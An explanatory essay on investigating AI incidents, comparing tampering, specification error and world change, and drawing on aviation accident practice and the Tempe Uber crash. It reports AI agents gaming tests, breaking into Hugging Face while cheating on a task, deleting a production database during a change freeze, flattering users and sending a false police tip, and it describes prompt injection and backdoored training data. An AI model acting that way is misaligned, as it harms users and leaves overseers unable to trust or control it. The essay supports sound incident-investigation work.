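# Telling tampering, specification error and world change apart after an AI incident

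## The three kinds of cause and what is left over

AI forensics is the investigation of AI systems after something has gone wrong. It usually deals with AI incidents, which are events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Investigators try to establish what the system did, why it did it and who is responsible for the result. In most cases, there are three competing explanations: someone interfered with the system, the system did what its makers built or told it to do and that was wrong, or conditions changed from those the system was made for.

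These causes can look very alike, as an invented case shows. A bank has an assistant, built on a language model, that advises small businesses on loans. In the spring it begins to recommend a bridging loan with high fees to customers who qualify for something cheaper. By the time a branch manager notices, 140 customers have signed. The first report to the bank's risk office contains the dates, the name of the loan and a dozen transcripts in which the assistant recommends it politely and gives reasons.

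Tampering could explain these facts, since a broker who earns commission on the loan could have slipped a doctored product sheet into the library that the assistant consults. A badly chosen objective could explain them too, since the bank may have tuned the assistant to maximise completed applications, and the bridging loan has the shortest form. A third possibility is that the loan was the cheapest option when the bank tested the assistant, and interest rates have moved since. The transcripts are compatible with all three explanations. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a similar case, in which a financial firm's assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. They list five plausible causes: poisoned training examples, a corrupted document, instructions hidden in something the assistant read, an update to the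 model, and weak checks on the tool that executes transactions. In their view, the central difficulty is separating causes that may look similar from the outside.

### Origins of the field

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave the first working definition of the field as the scientific and legal techniques for extracting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. They wanted findings that a court could accept. They wrote that an investigation should establish the sequence of events, whether the failure was malicious, who is responsible, where it happened and whether anyone could have prevented it. Their paper already contains the three explanations, scattered through a classification of evidence. They name misspecified objectives as a major cause of failure, describe deliberate manipulation of training data, and warn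 of systems that cannot adapt when conditions change. They also mention cosmic rays flipping bits in a computer's memory, a cause that fits none of the three.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *FALC* that a definition based on failure omits systems that worked properly while somebody used them to commit a crime. In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) had considered the related problem of systems that an attacker makes "malicious by design". For any confirmed incident, they asked whether the AI system caused it and why. In their example, an attacker buys a delivery drone whose objective is to carry a parcel from A to B, changes the objective so that the drone drops the parcel on a person, and restores the original setting after the attack. Police who seize the drone find the factory objective in place. Any comparison therefore has to use the system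 as it was at the moment of harm, which may differ from the system an investigator can examine later.

### The parts of a deployed system

An assistant that seems like one thing to a customer is made of several parts, and who can change them varies from part to part. Staeves and colleagues note that even people who believe they are talking directly to a model such as ChatGPT are using a larger system that includes a web interface, checks on the input and processing of the output.

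| Part | What it is | In the lending assistant | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds | A general language model with extra training on loan conversations | The model's developer |
| Instructions | Standing text placed ahead of every conversation, often called the system prompt | Rules on tone, suitability and which products to offer | The bank's product team |
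| Scaffold | Ordinary software that assembles the model's inputs, runs its tools and passes on its outputs | The chat page, the filters and the code behind them | The bank's engineers or a vendor |
| Tools | Functions the model can call to look something up or to act | An affordability calculator and the application form | The bank's engineers or a vendor |
| Retrieved documents | Texts that the scaffold fetches to suit the question | Product sheets and fee tables | Anyone with write access to the library |
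| Live inputs | Whatever arrives from outside while the system runs | Customers' messages and current interest rates | Almost anyone |

Before the model answers, the scaffold joins the instructions, documents and inputs into a single text, the context window, so a sentence in a product sheet reaches the model through the same channel as an instruction from the bank.

### Three comparisons

Tampering is deliberate interference with a system's parts, training data or inputs, by an outsider or an insider. The basic check is to compare the running system with the approved version, which is the recorded combination of model, instructions, code and tools that the organisation tested and cleared for use. If the bank's instructions file has a line that the approved copy lacks, and no one signed for it, the risk office has reason to suspect tampering but has not yet established it, because tampering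 requires intent and a careless engineer could have made the same change by mistake.

A specification error occurs when the system follows the objective or instructions it was given, but these differ from what its makers intended. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a likely case. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. The company suspected changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback. It wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. Users tend to reward agreement, so a system trained on their approval can learn to agree with them. Even with full access to its own model, OpenAI could only offer a hypothesis, which suggests that an outsider could have concluded little from the conversations alone.

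In a world change, the system stays as approved, but the conditions it meets move away from those it was built and tested for. To identify this, an investigator needs a record of the design conditions to compare with present ones. Engineers often notice the change as a distribution shift, a statistical difference between the data a system was built on and the data it now receives, but such a shift can have other causes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that statistical alarms often give little help in telling an internal fault, such as a parsing error, from an external change, such as the season. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) gives the example of customer activity data, where the same shift can follow from failed processing jobs, altered program logic or customers really behaving differently, and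 only the last of these is a world change.

### What is left over

An ordinary defect is a bug, misconfiguration or hardware fault that makes the system depart from its specification without anyone intending it. If the bank's software reads a monthly rate of 1.9% as an annual one, the bridging loan appears to be the cheapest product in the library, and the assistant, working as designed, recommends it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in the computing services that run AI models, lists many such faults, including invalid weights, badly configured deployment templates, memory leaks and missing monitoring data. A defect and an act of tampering can produce exactly the same altered file, so telling them apart requires evidence about what people did and intended.

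Specification error can be just as hard to tell apart from an ordinary defect. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an algorithm in Arkansas that cut the hours of home care disabled people received under Medicaid. Scrutiny in court revealed errors in how it handled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. These were ordinary defects if the code departed from the rules the state had approved, but specification errors if the rules themselves were wrong. In the latter case, correcting the code to match the rules would not have helped anyone.

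People also misuse systems that work. A loan officer could coax the assistant into recommending the bridging loan and then show the transcript to customers as independent advice. AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a 2026 playbook from an open project for practitioners, lists operator error among its five standard hypotheses, along with the possibility that the incident did not happen as described. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found an example of the latter in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

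Finally, an incident may consist of errors occurring at a rate that was already known. Suppose tests before approval had found unsuitable advice in 2% of conversations, and the bank had accepted that figure. Then 7,000 conversations would produce about 140 unsuitable recommendations with nothing newly wrong. The bank's case does not look like this, because background errors would probably scatter across products and months, whereas these cluster on one loan from one spring. An investigator still has to calculate how many errors the known rate would produce. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list harm from a faithfully functioning model among the possible causes, as a null hypothesis, so that nobody begins by assuming an attack.

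The public record supports their caution. Wang and colleagues catalogued incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 that involved AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injection. By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary. The catalogue cannot include successful tampering that nobody noticed, and language models assigned its labels, although a second, blind labelling agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72 cases. Even so, an investigator who starts from the research literature on attacks will expect far more of them than the record of harm contains.

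### Boundary cases

Prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in material a model reads, is tampering because somebody deliberately interferes with the inputs. A file check won't detect it, because the weights, instructions and code still match the approved version. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Such an attack leaves traces in the context window and in the source of the hidden text, but the context window may be gone within moments unless the operator logs it.

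Data poisoning is the planting of examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It happens before approval, so the organisation tests, approves and deploys a corrupted model, and the running system matches the approved version. Testing may miss the corruption if the attacker planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The comparison therefore has to include the training data and the history of changes to it, which Baggili and Behzadan had already listed as evidence. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's worked case, the cause is poisoned training data. The advisory firm has logs and documents but not the model, so it can show only that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. Only the model's provider can connect the behaviour to the training examples.

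A reward that encourages cheating is a specification error even when the result looks like an attack. Ezell and colleagues report that during one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to skip the tests meant to check its code. If a score counts passed tests but not whether the software works, skipping the tests is a good way to raise it. Such errors can also harm outside parties. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in exposed credentials and reached internal clusters, much like any other intrusion. But according to Wang and colleagues, it began with agents looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and no attacker directed them.

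An insider's change may be authorised in form only. Suppose a product manager at the bank submits a "routine wording update" that favours the bridging loan, and a busy colleague approves it unread. The new wording becomes part of the approved version. This is tampering if the manager meant to divert customers and hid that purpose, but a specification error if the manager thought the loan suited them. The files are identical in both cases, so investigators have to ask who gained, what the change request disclosed and what the reviewer saw. The same issue arose in May 2025, when a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues class this as a system prompt problem. Whether it was also tampering depends on what xAI's procedures permitted and what the person who made the edit intended.

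Some systems are unsuited to their setting from the day they are deployed. Hoffmann uses the term "integration harm" for harm from a working system in a mismatched setting, and cites an audit of Amazon's search engine during the coronavirus pandemic. The engine ranked products that misinformed people about vaccines above accurate ones, although its algorithms were promoting popular and relevant goods as normal. One can blame the pandemic or the objective. If the same objective would have done the same harm under the original conditions, the change in the world only made an existing specification error more visible.

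### Factors that cut across the three causes

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents differently, borrowing from the study of human error in safety-critical industries. System factors come from development and stay the same from one use to the next. They are the training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include the task definition, the available tools and the information the agent receives. Cognitive errors are visible failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of actions. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. These errors are the most direct cause of the harm, and result from system and contextual factors.

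Each kind of factor can carry any of the three causes, or an ordinary defect. The examples below come largely from their list.

| | Tampering | Specification error | World change | Ordinary defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Poisoned training or feedback data | Feedback that rewards approval over accuracy | Gaps in training on a subject that has since become common | Scaffold code that does not function as intended |
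| Contextual factors | Injected instructions in a web page or tool description | Vague or conflicting task instructions | Information that has gone out of date | A tool that fails or returns errors |
| Cognitive errors | Obeying a planted instruction | Pursuing the wrong goal competently | Relying on an assumption that no longer holds | Acting on a garbled figure |

As the bottom row shows, a finding such as "the model misread the fee table" describes only the last step before the harm and leaves open how the table or the model came to be that way. Ezell and colleagues concede that their own categories also overlap. A reward function, for example, is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise analysts to classify it wherever that best helps to identify a remedy.

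One incident can also have several causes. In EchoLeak, an attacker's email supplied the instruction, the scaffold failed to filter it, and the model followed it. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. Wang and colleagues point to a standing rule against changes, a task that seemed to require one, and credentials that gave the agent access to live data. The agent could not have reached the database without those credentials, but a less confused agent could have had the same access without doing harm.

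Statistics tend to hide such combinations because a database usually needs one label per incident. Wang and colleagues chose the cause closest to the agent's decision, while *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* used the cause that appeared earliest in the incident summary. The two rules could give the same event different labels, so a table of root causes partly depends on which rule its compilers used.

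### What depends on the answer

Containment comes first, but a measure that works for one cause can be useless for another. The standard steps in the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) include rolling back to an earlier model, isolating systems and blocking malicious inputs. Rolling back works well if someone altered the bank's assistant last month. It doesn't help if the approved objective was wrong, because the earlier model has the same fault, or if the problem is a change in interest rates. If the broker still has access to the document library, the bank must revoke that access before it repairs anything, or the doctored sheet will return.

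The right repair also depends on the cause. The framework's list ranges from retraining and patching models to cleansing data and replacing keys, and a wrong diagnosis leads to repairing the wrong part. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model. Retraining the model would leave the poisoned memory in place. Such mistakes can take time to surface because, as Microsoft observes of its own incident response, a change to a model's behaviour may not be immediately verifiable the way a conventional software patch is.

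Responsibility also depends on the cause, though the legal details vary by country and contract. After tampering, attention turns to the attacker and whoever should have kept the attacker out. After a specification error, it turns to the people who wrote and approved the objective, and after world change, to those with a duty to monitor the system after launch. Hoffmann argues that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm, so an organisation that treats every incident as a security matter will leave some of its own decisions unexamined.

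Reporting duties begin before the cause is clear. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. AI Investigations gives the limits as 15 days in general, 10 after a death, and 2 for widespread infringements or disruption of critical infrastructure, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that organisations covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, or DORA, its rules on digital resilience in finance, may owe further notifications when an AI incident affects essential services or computer systems. The bank may therefore have to file while tampering, a bad objective and a moving market are all still possible causes. An initial report may be incomplete, and listing the explanations that remain open keeps it accurate. According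 to AI Investigations, an incident's classification is a result of the investigation, and investigators rarely know it at the start.

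## Who investigates, and what aviation practice offers

An organisation has to choose its investigators before it knows the cause, and the choice limits which causes they can find. The bank whose assistant recommended the wrong loan could turn to its own risk office, the company that made the model, a forensic firm, an independent body or the police. Each would start from different evidence, and most would have something to lose from certain findings.

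| Investigator | What it can reach | What it has an interest in finding |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Weights, training data, change history and the engineers themselves | An attack from outside, or a fault that a patch has already cured |
| The deployer's staff | Instructions, documents, logs and settings, but rarely the weights | A fault in the model it bought |
| A hired firm | Whatever the client opens to it | A result that the client, its lawyers or its insurer can accept |
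| An independent body | What the law lets it demand, or what the company agrees to show | A lesson for the whole industry |
| The police | Anything a warrant covers, including a suspect's phone and bank records | A person who committed a crime |

Developers see the most, but Ezell and colleagues observe that they may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Developers with full access can still be slow to notice an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour in July 2026 and OpenAI realising that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a slower case. A model that Anthropic was testing sent a false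 tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard of it in early October.

Hired firms bring experience of other incidents, but other parties set the terms of their work. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), want insurers to keep panels of approved AI response firms and to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. That would produce better records, but it would also give the insurer a stake in the diagnosis, because a policy may cover an attack and exclude a design fault. AI investigations may also face a problem found in data breaches, where lawyers who direct the response often discourage the forensic firm from writing a full report because plaintiffs might later obtain it (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023).

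An independent body without legal powers needs the company's consent to investigate. For example, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) was based on six days of work at OpenAI and was published with redactions. Police with a warrant do not need consent. They can also trace money and question suspects, and tampering is hard to prove without such evidence. But a badly chosen objective is seldom a crime, and police who find no offender may close the case while the fault remains.

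Who is best placed to investigate an incident depends on its cause, which nobody knows at the start. Aviation deals with this by normally having safety investigators go first, under rules for when criminal investigators take over.

### The international rules

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight. The current edition of *Annex 13* (2024) makes preventing accidents and incidents the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires any such proceedings to be separate from the safety investigation.

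An investigation runs roughly as follows.

1. The state where the accident happened protects the evidence, takes custody of the aircraft and notifies the other states concerned. These include the states that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the state of the airline.
2. That state's investigation authority takes charge. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, stresses that the authority must be independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere.
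3. The other states appoint accredited representatives, who bring advisers, often from the manufacturer and the airline. A state that lost many citizens may send an expert. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* lists that expert's rights as visiting the scene, seeing the released facts and receiving the final report.
4. Within 30 days the authority issues a preliminary report, which contains facts and no conclusions about cause.
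5. The participating states comment on a draft. The final report should follow within 12 months, and if it does not, the authority publishes a statement on each anniversary of the accident.

Annex 13 also covers aviation's equivalent of tampering, which it calls unlawful interference. An investigator who suspects it must inform the security authorities at once.

### The American board and its parties

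In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this work. Its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes it as an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events in rail, road, marine, pipeline and commercial space transport. The agency is small for that task. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it asked for $145 million and 445 staff. The board determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to follow them.

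A staff of that size cannot know every engine and autopilot, so the board borrows expertise through its party system. The investigator in charge invites organisations that can supply technical specialists and whose people or products were involved. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, takes part by right. The specialists join groups that each cover one subject, such as engines or air traffic control, and establish the facts together, led by a board employee. No party may send a lawyer or an insurer's representative. When the fact-finding ends, parties may submit proposed findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause.

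The system works partly because the parties' interests conflict. An airline and an engine maker who examine the same broken blade have good reason to correct each other. The system is weaker when the parties share an interest, or when only one of them understands the technology. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a review requested by the board, warned that parties facing lawsuits have a motive to influence the inquiry, and recommended more use of outside experts. Injured people and their families are not included in the groups. An AI inquiry run the same way would include the developer of the bank's assistant and probably the bank itself, but none of the 140 customers.

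Flight recorders let investigators rely less on what the parties choose to say. One recorder keeps at least 25 hours of measurements such as speed, altitude and control positions, and on newer American airliners it must cover 88 parameters. The other records cockpit sound. Regulators decide what the devices must capture, and the casing has to survive impact and fire. Recordings can still be lost for mundane reasons. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and its two-hour loop overwrote the event.

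### Causes, contributing factors and crimes

Annex 13 defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident. A contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Neither term implies legal fault. The NTSB names a probable cause first and then lists what contributed to it. "Probable" means that the board has weighed the evidence and may be wrong. The ranking matters because journalists and chief executives tend to read only the first line. Australia's investigators list contributing factors without naming a probable cause.

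Under section 1131 of title 49 of the United States Code, the National Transportation Safety Board must give up investigative priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, determines that circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. The board may continue its own inquiry. Carelessness alone does not trigger the transfer. Congress added this rule in 2000, after TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI and the board had investigated side by side, with considerable friction, until the FBI found no evidence of a crime. The board eventually attributed the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank.

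Applied to AI, the same rule would send suspected tampering to the police and leave specification errors, world changes and ordinary defects with safety investigators. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face would be hard to handle under this rule. The company saw an intrusion and, as The Decoder reports, had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI recognised its own agents' work. The evidence from the first few days made it reasonable to suspect an intentional criminal act. An AI version of the rule would therefore need a way to return a case to safety investigators once it is clear that no human attacker was involved.

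### The death in Tempe

The NTSB has already fully investigated a fatal failure of an AI system. On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a lit road. The group's own driving system was in control, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to intervene if it failed. According to Streetsblog USA, pedestrians had used that stretch of road before, although the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away.

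The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) could reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in detail because the car had recorded its sensor data and decisions.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected an object and labelled it a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched the label between "vehicle" and "other" |
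| 2.6 | Changed the label to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | Labelled it "other" again, treated it as stationary and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Labelled it a bicycle on a collision course, dropped the plan and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The system therefore detected Herzberg early enough, but it failed to predict her path correctly because its predictions depended on how it labeled her. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an unidentified object would stay where it was. According to *Blind Spot*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the crash, each new label also reset the tracking, so the system lost the record of movement that would have shown Herzberg approaching the car's path. Even the label "pedestrian" might not have been enough, because the designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

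The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber's system had tended to brake or swerve for hazards that did not exist, so the engineers suppressed emergency manoeuvres and relied on the operator. They had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking whenever the computer was driving, because it was incompatible with their own system. The operator was looking at her phone, and Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video on it. She took the wheel a fraction of a second before impact.

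Specification error fits best of the three kinds of cause. The car behaved as its builders designed it to, and the findings contain no sign of interference. People were crossing roads away from crosswalks long before 2018, so the world had not changed either. Uber told the board that revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the collision. This amounts to a counterfactual test that changes the software and keeps the scene the same. The result is evidence that the old design mattered, although Uber ran the test itself and had revised the software after learning what the scene contained.

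The NTSB also examined the organisation. Uber's unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

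The criminal inquiry produced a narrower account. Tempe police concluded in 2018 that the operator could have avoided the crash by watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber bore no criminal liability, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Those outcomes may have been legally correct, but other developers would have learned almost nothing from them about tracking software or staffing. They could learn about both from the board's findings, but the board could not make anyone act on them. It recommended that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads, but NHTSA could reply by letter without adopting the requirement (NHTSA, 2020).

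### Two methods of analysis

Investigators use structured methods so that they look beyond the person nearest the accident. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann developed by studying military flying accidents, sorts causes into four levels. An analyst starts with the unsafe act and asks at each higher level what made the one below it possible. The Tempe findings fit these levels as follows.

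| HFACS level | Finding in Tempe |
|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched her phone |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | She was alone, with a monotonous task and a system that usually coped |
| Unsafe supervision | Managers rarely checked the footage from the camera facing the operator |
| Organisational influences | The unit had no formal safety plan and had removed the second operator |

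The method is quick, and its shared categories let analysts compare hundreds of accidents. The first row shows its weakness for AI. HFACS reserves that level for human acts, so analysts have to record the resetting of the tracking history as part of the operator's technical surroundings, even though the reset was arguably the most instructive fault in the car.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), describes a system as levels of controllers, from software and operators up to managers and regulators. Each controller issues commands, receives feedback and works from a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when a command is missing, wrong or late, often because feedback failed and the model no longer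 matches reality. This can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the procedure for applying STAMP to an accident. The analyst first states the loss, the hazard behind it and the constraints that should have prevented it, then draws the control structure as it actually operated. For each controller, the analyst examines what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed adequate at the time. The analyst then looks for flaws across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice, and finally drafts recommendations.

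Asking why each control seemed adequate in Tempe shows that each relied on another that somebody else had already weakened. Engineers could accept a one-second delay because an operator would be watching. Managers could remove the second operator because they believed that person mainly recorded data while the first watched the road. The remaining operator had sat through many uneventful trips and had reason to think the car would cope. A list of separate faults can miss this pattern. But CAST takes longer, needs access to people at every level and has no rule for ranking its findings.

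### The trouble with "root cause"

Both methods cast doubt on the idea of a "root cause", a phrase that appears in most official guidance on AI incidents. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in a 1990 paper on causality in accident analysis that a chain of causes has no natural end, and that analysts work backwards only until they reach something familiar that they know how to fix. Leveson adds that the idea of a single root cause is appealing because it is comforting to have only one thing to repair.

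An investigation could trace the Tempe crash to the operator's phone, the braking delay, the staffing decision or the state's light regulation. If any one of these had been different, the crash might not have happened, so the facts alone do not determine which is the root cause. A company that stops at the phone fires the operator. One that stops at the delay rewrites the braking code, and one that goes as far as the staffing decision has to question its own managers. A developer makes the same choice when it attributes an incident to a model that "cheated on its task". That explanation may be accurate, but it leaves out why training rewarded cheating and why anyone approved the result.

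Investigators have to stop somewhere, because tracing causes back indefinitely helps nobody. The objection is therefore strongest when they don't declare their stopping point. They can state in the report, for instance, that they follow each chain of causes back to the last decision that the developer, the deployer or a regulator could have made differently. Readers can then judge whether the investigators kept to that rule or stopped early where the findings became embarrassing.

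### How well aviation practice transfers

Copies of an AI model are more numerous than aircraft of one type, and closer to identical. This helps investigators, who can rerun the failed system many times, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft. It also means that the same fault may be doing harm elsewhere while they work. In aviation, the regulator can ground a fleet long before investigators finish. The FAA grounded the MD-11 after a cargo jet crashed in Kentucky in November 2025 and, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB News Updates* (2026), lifted the order after a review by Boeing. Identical copies also make incidents difficult to count. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find no settled answer to whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

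Another difference is that an airliner's design changes only with approval, while a developer may alter an assistant every week. A report that took 12 months would describe a system about fifty updates old. Its findings on the organisation might still apply, but the bank would need technical answers sooner. Aviation's practice of issuing a factual report at 30 days and an analysis later looks useful here, provided somebody keeps the version that failed. Ezell and colleagues ask for a log of changes to every version, and for investigators of severe incidents to have access to the same version and running environment as in the incident.

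Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. Aircraft makers also guard their designs, and the NTSB examines those designs under a law that restricts what it may disclose. For AI, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work on the developer's premises or through a purpose-built interface. Theft is a greater risk for AI in one respect, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, not just its design. A more basic problem is that the party system depends on rival experts, and often only the developer understands its own training process. Relying on the developer's expertise alone can go badly, as Boeing's assurances about the 737 MAX showed.

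No general rule requires AI systems to carry anything like a flight recorder. Apart from logging duties such as those in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, the record depends on what the developer and the customer have agreed. Ezell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers contracts under which the companies store no inputs or outputs by default. Even a complete log may not show why a system acted, because the reasoning that many models write out before acting does not always reflect the computation that produced the action. Investigators should therefore treat that reasoning more like a witness statement than an instrument reading.

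Finally, aviation has an agreed definition of an accident, in Annex 13, which determines when the authority begins an investigation. Sidhu and colleagues found that AI has several competing definitions of an incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm, while the AI Incident Database includes near harm. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, from which aviation learns a great deal with little harm. An AI board with as many staff as the NTSB could not investigate every wrong answer from a chatbot, so it would need a severity threshold and some freedom to choose representative cases.

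### Proposals for an AI investigation body

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a government agency that would deal only with the most extreme threats. The agency would perform root-cause analyses, with some white-box access, mainly to speed up investigations that would otherwise rely on inputs and outputs. Based on its findings, it could order AI providers to improve their security and safety procedures, which goes beyond the NTSB's powers. Companies will be less candid with an investigator who can also give them orders, which is one reason aviation keeps investigators and regulators apart.

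By May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, after the Hugging Face intrusion METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to deeper inquiries that independent researchers lead or at least review. Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

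METR requests correspondingly wide access. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Such a test could show that certain data contributed to a failure, while a search could show only that the data was there. But retraining a large model for each hypothesis would be expensive. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, so it proposes narrower early investigations to establish basic facts sooner.

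Insurers have a more modest version. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Their proposal is based on the system NASA runs for pilots and air traffic controllers, who report their own mistakes to an agency that does not regulate them. Such a database can help people find patterns, but someone would still have to examine the model and question the engineers.

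Hoefer describes October 2026 guidance from three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse root causes and strengthen controls before resuming. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the investigation with the developer. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. They exclude actions that an adversary directed, for example by prompt injection, so a developer has to rule out tampering to be sure which kind of incident it is reporting.

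Hoefer raises the main legal objection to candid reports, which is that they help plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as engineers. American aviation law partly solves this problem by barring the use of NTSB reports, including their findings on cause, in civil suits for damages, although litigants may use the facts investigators gathered. Congress could extend that protection to AI inquiries. Injured people would lose convenient evidence but keep access to the underlying facts, which seems fair if the reports become more honest as a result. Because the protection covers only civil suits, it would do less to reassure a company that fears prosecution.

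Others doubt that new law would solve the problem. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans complained in December 2026 that the government was not enforcing existing laws, while House Democrats planned inquiries into AI companies. Existing agencies already have some relevant powers. The NTSB can investigate AI in vehicles, and European market-surveillance authorities can demand documents after a serious incident. But the European authorities also enforce the AI Act, so a company that talks to them is giving information to a body that may penalise it.

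Several bills in Congress would add parts of a system for investigating AI incidents. *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) describes one that would require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. The AI Incident Reporting Act, announced by the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced models to report to the Secretary of Commerce. These measures deal with information and would not create an investigator. The proposal closest to a board is a bipartisan bill described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, November 18, 2026). The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 to study major computer intrusions, is a discouraging precedent. It had no power to compel evidence, and the department dismissed its members in January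 2025.

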